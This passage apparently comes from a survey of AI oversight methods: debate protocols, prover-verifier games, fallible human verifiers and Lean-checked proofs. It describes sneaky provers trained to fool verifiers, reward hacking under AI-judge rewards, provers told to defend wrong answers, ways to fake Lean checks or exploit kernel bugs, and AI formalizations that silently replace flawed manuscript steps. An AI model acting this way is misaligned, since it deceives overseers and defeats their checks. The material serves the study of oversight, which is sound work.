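| Gives the claim 20%, then lowers the studies to match | 0.022 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.289 |

The estimator in the last row gives an 80% chance that two of the six supporting studies don't hold up, with every pair equally likely. This fits its figure of 20% for the claim, but it gives each study only a 73% chance of holding up. The prover picks one study, the person confirms that it holds up, and the prover gains 0.267. The estimator therefore loses least by giving honest probabilities from the start.

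The estimator has to give up that much on some study because the claim is stable. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. In the example, ρ is 3 because reversing the majority takes errors in two of the six supporting studies. If two thirds of the studies in a large literature support the drug, ρ is 4.

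An argument with 1,000 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,000. If the payoffs are still set for a ρ of 3 and the conclusion is true, the estimator can claim that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, with every step equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step then has a 99.9% probability of being correct, so the honest prover can gain at most 0.001. A prover whose argument has a flaw it can't locate earns zero on average, so the judge can still barely tell the two apart. Setting the payoffs for a ρ of 1,000 would protect the honest prover, but would guarantee it a gain of only a millionth.

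The paper's main theorem has two parts. Suppose there are d rounds of subclaims, the breakdown is ρ-stable and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly. Then an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is. In the other direction, for any strategy the prover might use, some estimator of limited size can hold the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

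where η can be made as small as desired by using a larger estimator. This second part doesn't require stability, so obfuscation gains a dishonest prover almost nothing on average. A prover that maximizes its payoff against an estimator that adapts to it will therefore answer nearly all questions correctly, as long as it has stable arguments to offer.

The theorem shows that such an estimator exists, but not how to train one. The proof starts with uninformative probabilities and corrects them wherever the prover could use its own abilities to tell them from the truth. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The estimator's size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For nine subclaims, that factor alone is about 134 million.

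The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The July 2026 revision, which the account above follows, uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

### Whether the problem is solved

Commenting on the forum announcement of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. She also found the title a bit misleading. Irving agreed and added that the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem.

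Jacob Pfau, who has co-written other work on debate with Irving, asked why she thought so, since a dishonest prover could no longer win by obfuscating. Barnes answered that she had always seen the difficulty as letting honest arguments through, since anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Her 2020 post had described the problem as distinguishing certain honest arguments from obfuscated dishonest ones, and she thought the new protocol didn't solve its examples. In another comment, she pointed out that the stability condition excludes any proof that needs all its steps to be correct.

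The protocol improves on the earlier ones because a dishonest prover can no longer expect to benefit from an argument that nobody can check. This does little for an overseer with a long proof, since the protocol would reject the proof whether or not it was sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

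*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) made the limit more precise. In its protocol, the prover says which subclaims are true, and the opponent either objects that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them or picks one to dispute. Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim that needs a majority. If the claim is false, the prover must have wrongly described at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who doesn't know which ones can pick at random from the papers said to support the claim and have at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding one. But if the prover says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, so the opponent can object and win even if the prover is telling the truth.

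With five rounds and a ρ of 4, the opponent has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so about 3,000 debates on the same claim give a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim has 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 9.5 billion subclaims. This protocol also gives a guarantee for each question, while the 2025 theorem covers only the average over many questions. Honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

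Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can find a flaw with many fewer than ρ^d checks if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it uses people's answers to questions but no information about how they reach them. For an argument with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ^d is about 1,000 however the prover divides it up, so debate needs about as many checks as reading the whole argument. Barnes's objection therefore holds for every protocol of this kind, and any improvement has to come from using more information about the steps themselves. In a formal proof, for example, explicit rules determine whether each step is correct.

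All these results also assume that the opponent knows roughly what the prover knows. A commenter asked Irving about a prover that knows where the flaw in its argument is when the opponent doesn't. He replied that the two AIs have to be similar and that the opponent should be able to see the prover's reasoning or context. A much stronger prover may find arguments that the opponent can't answer.

### Experiments with weaker judges

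In most of the early experiments, the debaters had read a long text, and the judge, who had not, answered a question about it from their arguments and short quotations. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, people served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, AI models debated, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to debate made judges significantly more accurate. In all these studies, the judges would have had little trouble understanding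 the text if allowed to read it.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate on questions of the same kind. They used small Llama models, mainly one with a billion parameters, and a stronger AI in place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and the prover hardly changed from its starting model. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest trained for only 120 rounds.

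Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, not just to scale. Their evidence makes it hard to tell whether they are right. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's outputs were nearly all close to 50%. A prover that can't break down a claim coherently doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Guan and Hou also note that their debates were too shallow for obfuscation to arise and that they didn't measure it.

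Larger models have given better results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, using another AI's judgement as the reward. When they trained a single model, the judge's scores kept rising, but accuracy rose and then fell because the model had learned to write answers that scored well even when they were wrong. When two models debated, scores and accuracy rose together.

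*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) tested the same effect without training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini debated programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs in front of weaker judges. The researchers generated several versions of each contribution and kept the one the judge preferred. Choosing from ten versions raised accuracy by 20 to 40%, but in some settings it also selected answers that fooled the judge. Adding more rounds of debate reduced this problem. Optimizing both debaters worked no better than optimizing only the one that proposed answers, although the theory relies on competition between improving debaters.

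In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), one model proposed a solution to a code, logic or mathematics problem, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judges did just as well with only the critic's opening statement as they did with extra rounds of rebuttal. The two results may be compatible, because extra rounds helped mainly when the researchers selected arguments that the judge liked, which is also what training does.

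That study scored judges by macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, because advice from one side can make a judge more willing to accept everything. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

The 2020 physics debates are still the clearest test of arguments that the judge couldn't follow. In them, dishonest debaters could often build arguments that the honest side couldn't refute. The weaker models that judged code and formal proofs may also have been unable to follow the arguments. But the researchers in those studies knew the right answers and measured how often the judge was right, not whether it failed on arguments with flaws that neither debater could locate. Barnes wants future studies to use well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether they get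 the right answer with very high reliability. Showing a statistically significant improvement over a baseline takes many debates, which in practice have to be cheap and shallow.

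## Evidence for a slow and fallible reader

Real reviewers get tired, misread things and run out of time, and classical interactive proofs don't allow for this. Formal work on debate, and on single-prover alternatives such as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), avoids the problem by using human judgements to define what is correct.

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues worked out what remains of an interactive proof when the verifier makes mistakes. Their example is a conference organizer who asks a large language model (LLM) for a schedule, which the LLM claims has no conflicts. The organizer lists everything that must hold, such as that a speaker called Lee is never due in two sessions at once. The review then goes as follows:

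1. The organizer sets δ, the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and a limit on the number of rounds.
2. The organizer picks an item from the list at random and asks the LLM for the relevant records.
3. The organizer compares the LLM's answer with the original records. If the check fails, the organizer rejects the claim.
4. If the check passes, a score that started at 1 rises by a factor that depends on how informative the check was.
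5. The organizer accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects if the rounds run out first.

The theory describes round m with three numbers:

- q_m is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the reviewer carries it out correctly.
- c_m is the lowest chance that the reviewer carries out the check correctly.
- a_m is the lowest chance that an honest LLM gives an adequate answer, meaning one that is truthful and complete enough for a true claim to pass a correctly executed check.

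A false claim therefore passes round m with probability at most 1 − c_m(1 − q_m), and a passed check multiplies the score by one over this number. The first theorem says that the reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the LLM adapts its answers. The second says that the reviewer accepts a true claim from an honest LLM with probability at least

a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K,

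where K is the number of rounds the score needs to reach 1/δ.

If a_m × c_m is 0.9 in every round, the guaranteed chance that the reviewer accepts a true claim falls to 0.9⁵ = 0.59 after five rounds and 0.35 after ten. The actual chance may be higher, because a reviewer who makes a mistake in a check may still pass it.

Suppose the LLM always answers adequately, the reviewer carries out 90% of checks correctly, and a correct check catches a false claim half the time. The last column uses the payoffs from the first section, with 70% of claims true, and doesn't count the effort of reading.

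| Checks that must all pass | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 90% | 1.35 |
| 2 | 30% | 81% | 2.95 |
| 4 | 9% | 66% | 3.77 |
| 5 | 5% | 59% | 3.68 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 35% | 2.42 |

The value peaks at four checks for this reviewer, whereas for one who never errs it would keep rising towards 7 as the review got longer. With five such checks, the reviewer would have to carry out each one correctly about 98% of the time to bring false acceptance below 5% and still accept at least 90% of true claims.

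Small checks still have an advantage if they are much easier than one big one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check a matrix product with the same total effort, either by repeating the whole multiplication or by running five of Freivalds' random checks. In their model, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3% with the five checks and at most 6.2% with the full multiplication, which is exact but easy to get wrong. The result depends on the figures they assumed for how taxing each task is. If the full multiplication were half as taxing, it would meet their targets too.

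The numbers are much worse when a single fault makes a claim false. A schedule with 100 requirements and one conflict passes a random check 99% of the time. With δ at 5% and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, reaching the required score takes 332 passed checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls almost to zero. Even a reviewer who makes one mistake in a thousand checks would need 299 passed checks, which is more work than checking all 100 requirements once, and would be guaranteed to accept only 74% of conflict-free schedules.

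The organizer may also want to follow hunches, which Zhang and colleagues allow as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a random check from the full list. If that chance is one half, each passed check provides roughly half as much evidence. Asking only for an explanation provides no evidence and uses up a round.

Zhang and colleagues tested no human reviewers. Their link to classical interactive proofs treats the verifier as an algorithm, and they say that an actual human "would require separate formalization". The hardest number to justify is c_m, because it has to hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the LLM words accurate answers so that they are confusing to check. An average success rate from an experiment would not establish that.

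### The effective verifier

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, Zhang and Sedoc (2025) introduced the "Effective Verifier", a user who checks and challenges an LLM's claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) explain the assumption that this verifier can confirm valid answers and spot errors before getting tired. They consider this feasible because the LLM has to construct the whole argument, while the verifier examines one step at a time.

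With such a verifier, a longer conversation reduces both kinds of error. If each round ends in a further challenge with probability p, the verifier accepts a true claim within T rounds with probability at least 1 − p^T. When p is one half, that probability is at least 99.9% after ten rounds. This benefit is absent in the 2026 theory because a person who misreads a single answer can permanently reject a true claim.

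Sedoc and colleagues tested the idea in May 2026 with a second AI model as the verifier. The prover answered a multiple-choice question and backed it with three to five smaller claims. The verifier could accept, reject, or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. An answer counted as high-confidence if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

One test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The high-confidence group covered 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of its answers were right, compared with 52.2% of the others. Asking Sonnet each question eight times, and trusting it only when all eight answers agreed, gave 91.5% accuracy on 72% of the questions, but took eight model calls per question instead of about three.

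On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the same pair did worse than chance. Of the high-confidence answers, 15.2% were right, compared with 22.3% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it couldn't evaluate at all. They describe this collapse as a warning sign that an overseer can see without knowing the right answers, but Zhang and colleagues point out that calculating the gap between the two groups requires knowing them. They also note that the reversal could be due to chance.

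Their September paper reports how often the verifiers accepted right first answers (a in the payoff model) and wrong ones (b). For Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond, it uses results in which Haiku accepted only 55% of answers unchanged. The last column shows what the verifier's verdicts would be worth to a principal with the standard payoffs when 70% of the work is good.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | a | b | Value |
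|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 0.67 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 0.54 | 0.04 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.73 | 0.37 | 1.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.25 | 0.32 | −1.1 |

Haiku went from a useful verifier to a harmful one when only the difficulty of the questions changed. A principal who had measured its accuracy on GPQA Diamond would have had no warning that this would happen.

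Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on every GPQA Diamond question, and Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be chance. Sonnet was only following instructions in these tests, and a prover trained to get past Haiku might do much better.

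### People judging against the clock

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied how AI training that ignores human reviewers affects them. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

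OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes an experiment in which human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each of a model's solutions was correct. They could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the solutions came from early in the model's training. With solutions from after the training, they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where an overseer most needs a reliable reader.

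Rewarding a model for human approval can also lead people to misjudge its work. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model on human feedback made its answers more convincing but not more often correct, so evaluators made more errors when judging them.

Other experiments tried to help the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps and their combined verdict was unreliable, which casts doubt on the hope that smaller checks make people accurate. In a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, LLM explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. More encouragingly, people in a study by Ma and colleagues (2025) made better decisions about graduate admissions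 when they deliberated with an LLM, although the researchers called the task exploratory.

The contractors in the 45-second test could probably have solved the problems with more time, and the debate judges could have read the story. Both cases show how competent readers perform when rushed. An overseer who couldn't follow a proof even after a year of study might fail in other ways.

### Training a producer to be checkable

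An overseer who controls the training can require the AI to produce work that a weaker reader can check. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2021, called a prover-verifier game, and tried it in toy settings. Kirchner and colleagues developed it for language models. They used a large model as the prover and a much smaller one as the verifier, with about a thousandth of the computing power behind its initial training. One round goes as follows:

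1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions that provers wrote in all the earlier rounds.
2. They tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns more for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover earns more for incorrect ones that do.
3. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful prover's right ones.
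4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start the next round, with both models reset to their original state.

A trick that worked in one round should therefore fail in the next. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a wrong solution that fooled the verifier. The researchers also trained separate attackers against the finished verifiers, and these attackers took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds.

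Contractors with the same time limit became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end of training, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. But the method kept only half of the accuracy gain from training on correct answers alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

In a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, the contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This would not be surprising, since only the verifier learned from each round's tricks. The training therefore helps people read honest work but doesn't protect them from a producer that intends to deceive them.

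The verifier's size also matters. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were also hard to read. Nobody knows which size best represents a human overseer, and the answer may differ between arithmetic and software. The method also requires knowing the correct answers during training. For work that nobody can check, it would depend on clear writing carrying over from problems with known answers, which the researchers didn't test.

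One way to avoid the legibility tax is to separate solving the problem from explaining the solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first trained a solver for accuracy alone, then trained a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, 57.0% of the solver's solutions were correct, as were 56.9% of the rewritten ones. A model trained in the original way got 22.3% right.

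These were small, old models, and Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on people. They suggest the score may also have been low because the model trained in the original way had no room to reason before writing its proof. The rewritten solution only has to reach the same answer as the solver, not follow its reasoning. That is enough to check whether the answer is right, but it may mislead someone who wants to know how the AI found it.

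Other researchers have taken the games beyond school mathematics. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) put several prover-verifier protocols into one framework and tested them on a small version of the graph problem and on checking code with language models.

### When readable work is worth the loss

Suppose that an overseer can ask for readable work, which is worth 8 when good instead of 10 and gets the strong reader's accuracy (a = 0.9, b = 0.1). The alternative is unreadable work, worth 10 when good, with the weak reader's accuracy (a = 0.6, b = 0.4). Bad work still costs 30, and 70% of the work is good. Before reading costs, readable work yields

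0.7 × 0.9 × 8 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 30 = 4.14,

and unreadable work yields 0.6. Readable work would still be the better choice if good pieces were worth only 2.4. A producer paid for acceptance would also put up with four times as much extra effort to do it well, as the first section's condition on effort shows.

The advantage shrinks as the producer becomes more reliable, because the overseer can then accept unreadable work without looking at it.

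| Share of work that is good | Readable, strong reader | Unreadable, weak reader | Unreadable, accepted unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.14 | 0.60 | −2.00 |
| 90% | 6.18 | 4.20 | 6.00 |
| 95% | 6.69 | 5.10 | 8.00 |

When at least about 91% of the work is good, the overseer does better to accept the unreadable version on trust. The threshold is lower if reading takes a lot of effort. This assumes the overseer knows the share of good work. To find that out, someone has to judge a lot of the producer's work, which is hard if none of it is readable.

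Making work checkable may also make it correct less often, as it did in the experiments. Kim and Lee report that in Kirchner and colleagues' study, the checkable model was 60% accurate and the model trained only to be correct was 80% accurate. If good work is worth 10 in both cases, the readable work yields 4.2 with the strong reader, while the unreadable work yields 2.4 with the weak reader or 2 unread. In Kim and Lee's own figures, the original method's accuracy is 22.3%, too low for its work to be worth having with the strong reader, and the solver's is 57.0%, too low with the weak reader. The rewritten solutions would yield 3.8 if people could judge them as well as the strong reader does.

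### When requiring evidence loses information

Requiring a producer to back up its claims can help an overseer, but Lizzeri, Lou and Perego (2026) show in *The Limits of Verifiability* that it can also do harm. In their model, the sender (here, the producer) knows more than the evidence can prove, and the two sides share some of their aims. This creates a tradeoff between credibility and flexibility. Tying the sender's claims to the evidence makes them more credible, but it stops the sender from reporting what it knows when the evidence points the wrong way. Verifiable evidence helps communication when the two sides' interests differ enough and hinders it when they are close enough. In the second case, full disclosure of the evidence is inefficient and cannot be sustained in equilibrium.

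An AI might know, for example, that a program passed its tests only because they missed an important case, or failed them because of a fault in the test machine. Suppose that test results pass 90% of good work and 10% of bad, that anyone can read them, and that the AI knows the truth. With the standard payoffs, an overseer who relies on the tests earns 5.4, while one who trusts an AI that shares the overseer's aims earns 7. But if the AI wants everything accepted, an overseer who trusts it accepts everything and loses 2.

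If t is the chance that the AI shares the overseer's aims, trusting its word has an expected value of 7t − 2(1 − t) = 9t − 2. This is better than relying on the tests only if t is above 82%. An overseer who can't estimate t well would do better to insist on the evidence, even if that means losing some of what the AI knows.

The overseer can use both. Lizzeri and colleagues find that unverifiable statements can complement verifiable evidence by putting it in context when it is misleading. In the example, the overseer could accept work only if it passes the tests and the AI doesn't object. An AI that wants everything accepted will never object, so the overseer still earns 5.4. An AI that shares the overseer's aims will object to bad work that passed the tests, which raises the overseer's earnings to 6.3. The overseer still can't use what the AI knows about good work that failed the tests, because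 an AI that wanted everything accepted would make the same excuse for bad work.

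## Long proofs checked by machine

Software can do most of the reading for an overseer when the work is a mathematical proof. Somebody first has to write the proof in a language precise enough for a program to check, and a proof assistant provides both the language and the checker. OpenAI and Alpöge both used Lean, a proof assistant that began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for checking that software works as intended.

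### What a person still has to read

This complete Lean file proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines n as even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. The next two lines are the formal statement that a + b is even whenever a and b are. The last two lines prove this by taking the numbers j and k for which a = 2j and b = 2k and showing that a + b is twice j + k.

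The proof uses "rw" for the final bit of algebra. This is one of many small programs, called tactics, that fill in routine steps. Lean turns the whole proof into one long chain of elementary steps, and Lean's kernel, a small central program, checks each step against fixed logical rules. If a bug in a tactic produces a bad chain, the kernel rejects it, so it doesn't matter whether a tactic, a person or an AI wrote the proof.

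The chain ends in axioms, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick a member from any collection that has one. The third makes things equal once a definition has grouped them together, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. Most mathematicians accept all three.

Now suppose the first line said n = k instead of n = 2 * k. Every number would then be "even", and a nearly identical file would pass the kernel. The theorem would be true, but it wouldn't be about even numbers. A producer could also add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or write "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning in place of a missing proof. Anyone who relies on a Lean theorem still has to:

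1. read the formal statement and the definitions it uses,
2. look at the list of axioms, which Lean prints on request,
3. trust the kernel, and the compiler and computer that run it,
4. make sure that the kernel checked the same theorem that they read.

The proof isn't on this list, although it usually makes up nearly all of the text.

The fourth item matters because a Lean file can run its own programs during compilation, so a hostile producer could try to fake a successful check. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025), one user recalled that when somebody proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, other users immediately found ways to cheat it. A tool called Comparator guards against such cheating. It takes the statement the overseer wants proved from one file and the producer's proof from another, then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement using only permitted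 axioms. The overseer should control the file with the statement, just as Glazer and Rubinstein's listener, not the speaker, had to choose the groups of facts.

The third item became more pressing in August 2026. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator de Moura (2026) reported that AI agents are very good at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel. He published two reports that month on bugs that made the kernel unsound. Such a bug may never let a false proof through by accident, but a prover who knows about it can prove anything, so the kernel's soundness error is 1.

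Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved it consistent, meaning that it can't accept contradictory claims as long as standard set theory is free of contradiction. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and a compiler bug could still cause errors. Another kernel, con-ron, therefore repeats con-leche's method in a different programming language, Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

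These tools help only if somebody uses them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, looks at the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with some Lean code, but in many cases nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests. Three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error.

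### Two proofs that referees could not finish

In 1976, mathematicians first faced a proof too long to check by hand. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four-colour theorem, that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. They considered the smallest map that would need five colours and showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that none of these could occur in such a map, because a four-colouring of the rest of the map could always be extended to cover the arrangement, if necessary after some recolouring.

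Nobody could repeat the computer's part of the four color theorem's proof by hand, and few people closely checked the part they could read, which ran to hundreds of pages of diagrams. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in the proof assistant Coq that covered both parts.

The second case is Johannes Kepler's conjecture of 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof consisting of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who worked on it for several years. They reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they couldn't certify the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the written part in 2005.

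With the payoffs used earlier, a 99% chance of being right is far above the 75% a principal needs before accepting. Even a perfect check would add only 0.3 to an expected value of 9.6. Hales nevertheless worked with over twenty colleagues for more than a decade on a complete formal proof, which they finished in 2014. A theorem is worth more checking than a single decision because other people will build on it.

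In other cases there are too few competent referees. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked Lean users in 2020 to check one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough. Half a year later they found it correct. The work was slow, since formalizing one page of a textbook could take days or weeks even when Lean already had all the concepts.

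In all these cases, people first wrote an argument for other people to read, then translated it into a formal proof. The formal proof was meant to remove a remaining doubt about something specialists broadly understood. AI systems have made formal proofs easy enough to produce that the formal proof can come first, with the readable version written afterwards or not at all.

### The wrong proof of a true theorem

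In September 2026, OpenAI released a Navier–Stokes proof as both a 166-page manuscript and a Lean version. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. The official description allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid, and OpenAI claimed a breakdown under such a force. An overseer would want to know whether the Lean theorem states the prize problem correctly and whether the manuscript's argument holds, but Lean's kernel checks neither.

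Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, focus on the second. In a simple example, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that compiled. Anyone who took the compiled proof as a check of the original argument would have accepted a false calculation.

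They then found two mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. Lemma 8.6 in the manuscript concerns one function calculated from another. According to the lemma, controlling m + 4 derivatives of the input is enough to control m derivatives of the result. The closest Lean theorem requires control of m + 5 derivatives of the input, so it proves less.

The manuscript's figure comes from a short calculation that breaks the input into waves of different frequencies k. If m + 4 derivatives of the input are bounded, the size of each wave falls at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies this by |k|^m, and calculating the result from the input multiplies it by at most another |k|, up to a constant. That leaves 1/|k|³, which has a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. The Lean proof uses a sum with 1/|k|⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative. The manuscript's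 calculation appears sound, but Lean checked a different one.

The other mismatch is equation (10.19), a step towards showing that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The Lean version proves a bound that contains an extra quantity. The manuscript cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof is longer and uses an easier fact about the same operation.

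Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the manuscript is wrong. They object that readers may trust the manuscript because of a check that didn't cover its argument. OpenAI describes its repository as containing Lean formalizations "of the results presented in" its papers. A mathematician who quotes Lemma 8.6 in later work might reasonably think that Lean had checked the figure of four, although "results" could be taken to mean only the main theorems.

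An AI's Lean proof can differ from the manuscript it is meant to formalize because the AI succeeds as soon as the kernel accepts any proof. If a step in the manuscript is wrong or hard to formalize, the AI has more reason to replace it than to report it. An overseer who wants the manuscript checked therefore needs to ask for a list of every place where the two differ. Anthropic warns of the same problem in FlashProve, its prototype for proving which AI model wrote a reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team doesn't promise that its paper, Lean proofs and running code all match.

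### How hard it is to check one statement

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem from which they conclude that no AI could always translate mathematics faithfully into a formal language, even with a device that solved the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop).

The proof relies on definitions that may not define anything. For example, let N be the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution, where n, x and y are whole numbers from 0 upwards. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's usual way of writing "the smallest member of a set" returns 0 when the set is empty, and a Lean file by Bastounis and colleagues that uses this definition compiles. A faithful translator would have noticed that N doesn't exist.

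It is easy to notice with x + y = n, but can be arbitrarily difficult with other equations. Bastounis and colleagues show that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every equation in an infinite list, whether such a smallest number exists. More complicated definitions make the problem even harder.

A person may still be able to check one short statement. The halting problem is unsolvable in general, but a programmer can still see that a particular ten-line program stops. The theorem rules out a translator that answers correctly for every text. It doesn't rule out one that sometimes declines to answer, or prevent an overseer with plenty of time from checking a single page of definitions.

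It does matter when there are many statements. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Lean users then examined the results, and one of them couldn't find a single formalized statement without a fatal error in a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements. Reading all 45,000 declarations at five minutes each would take a person about 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

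### Checking the Riemann proof

Alpöge asked readers to check very little by hand. His main theorem uses the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, where it existed before he and Claude began:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Mathematicians have always excluded the zeros at the negative even numbers. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input, so Mathlib assigns one. The condition s ≠ 1 keeps that assigned value out of the hypothesis.

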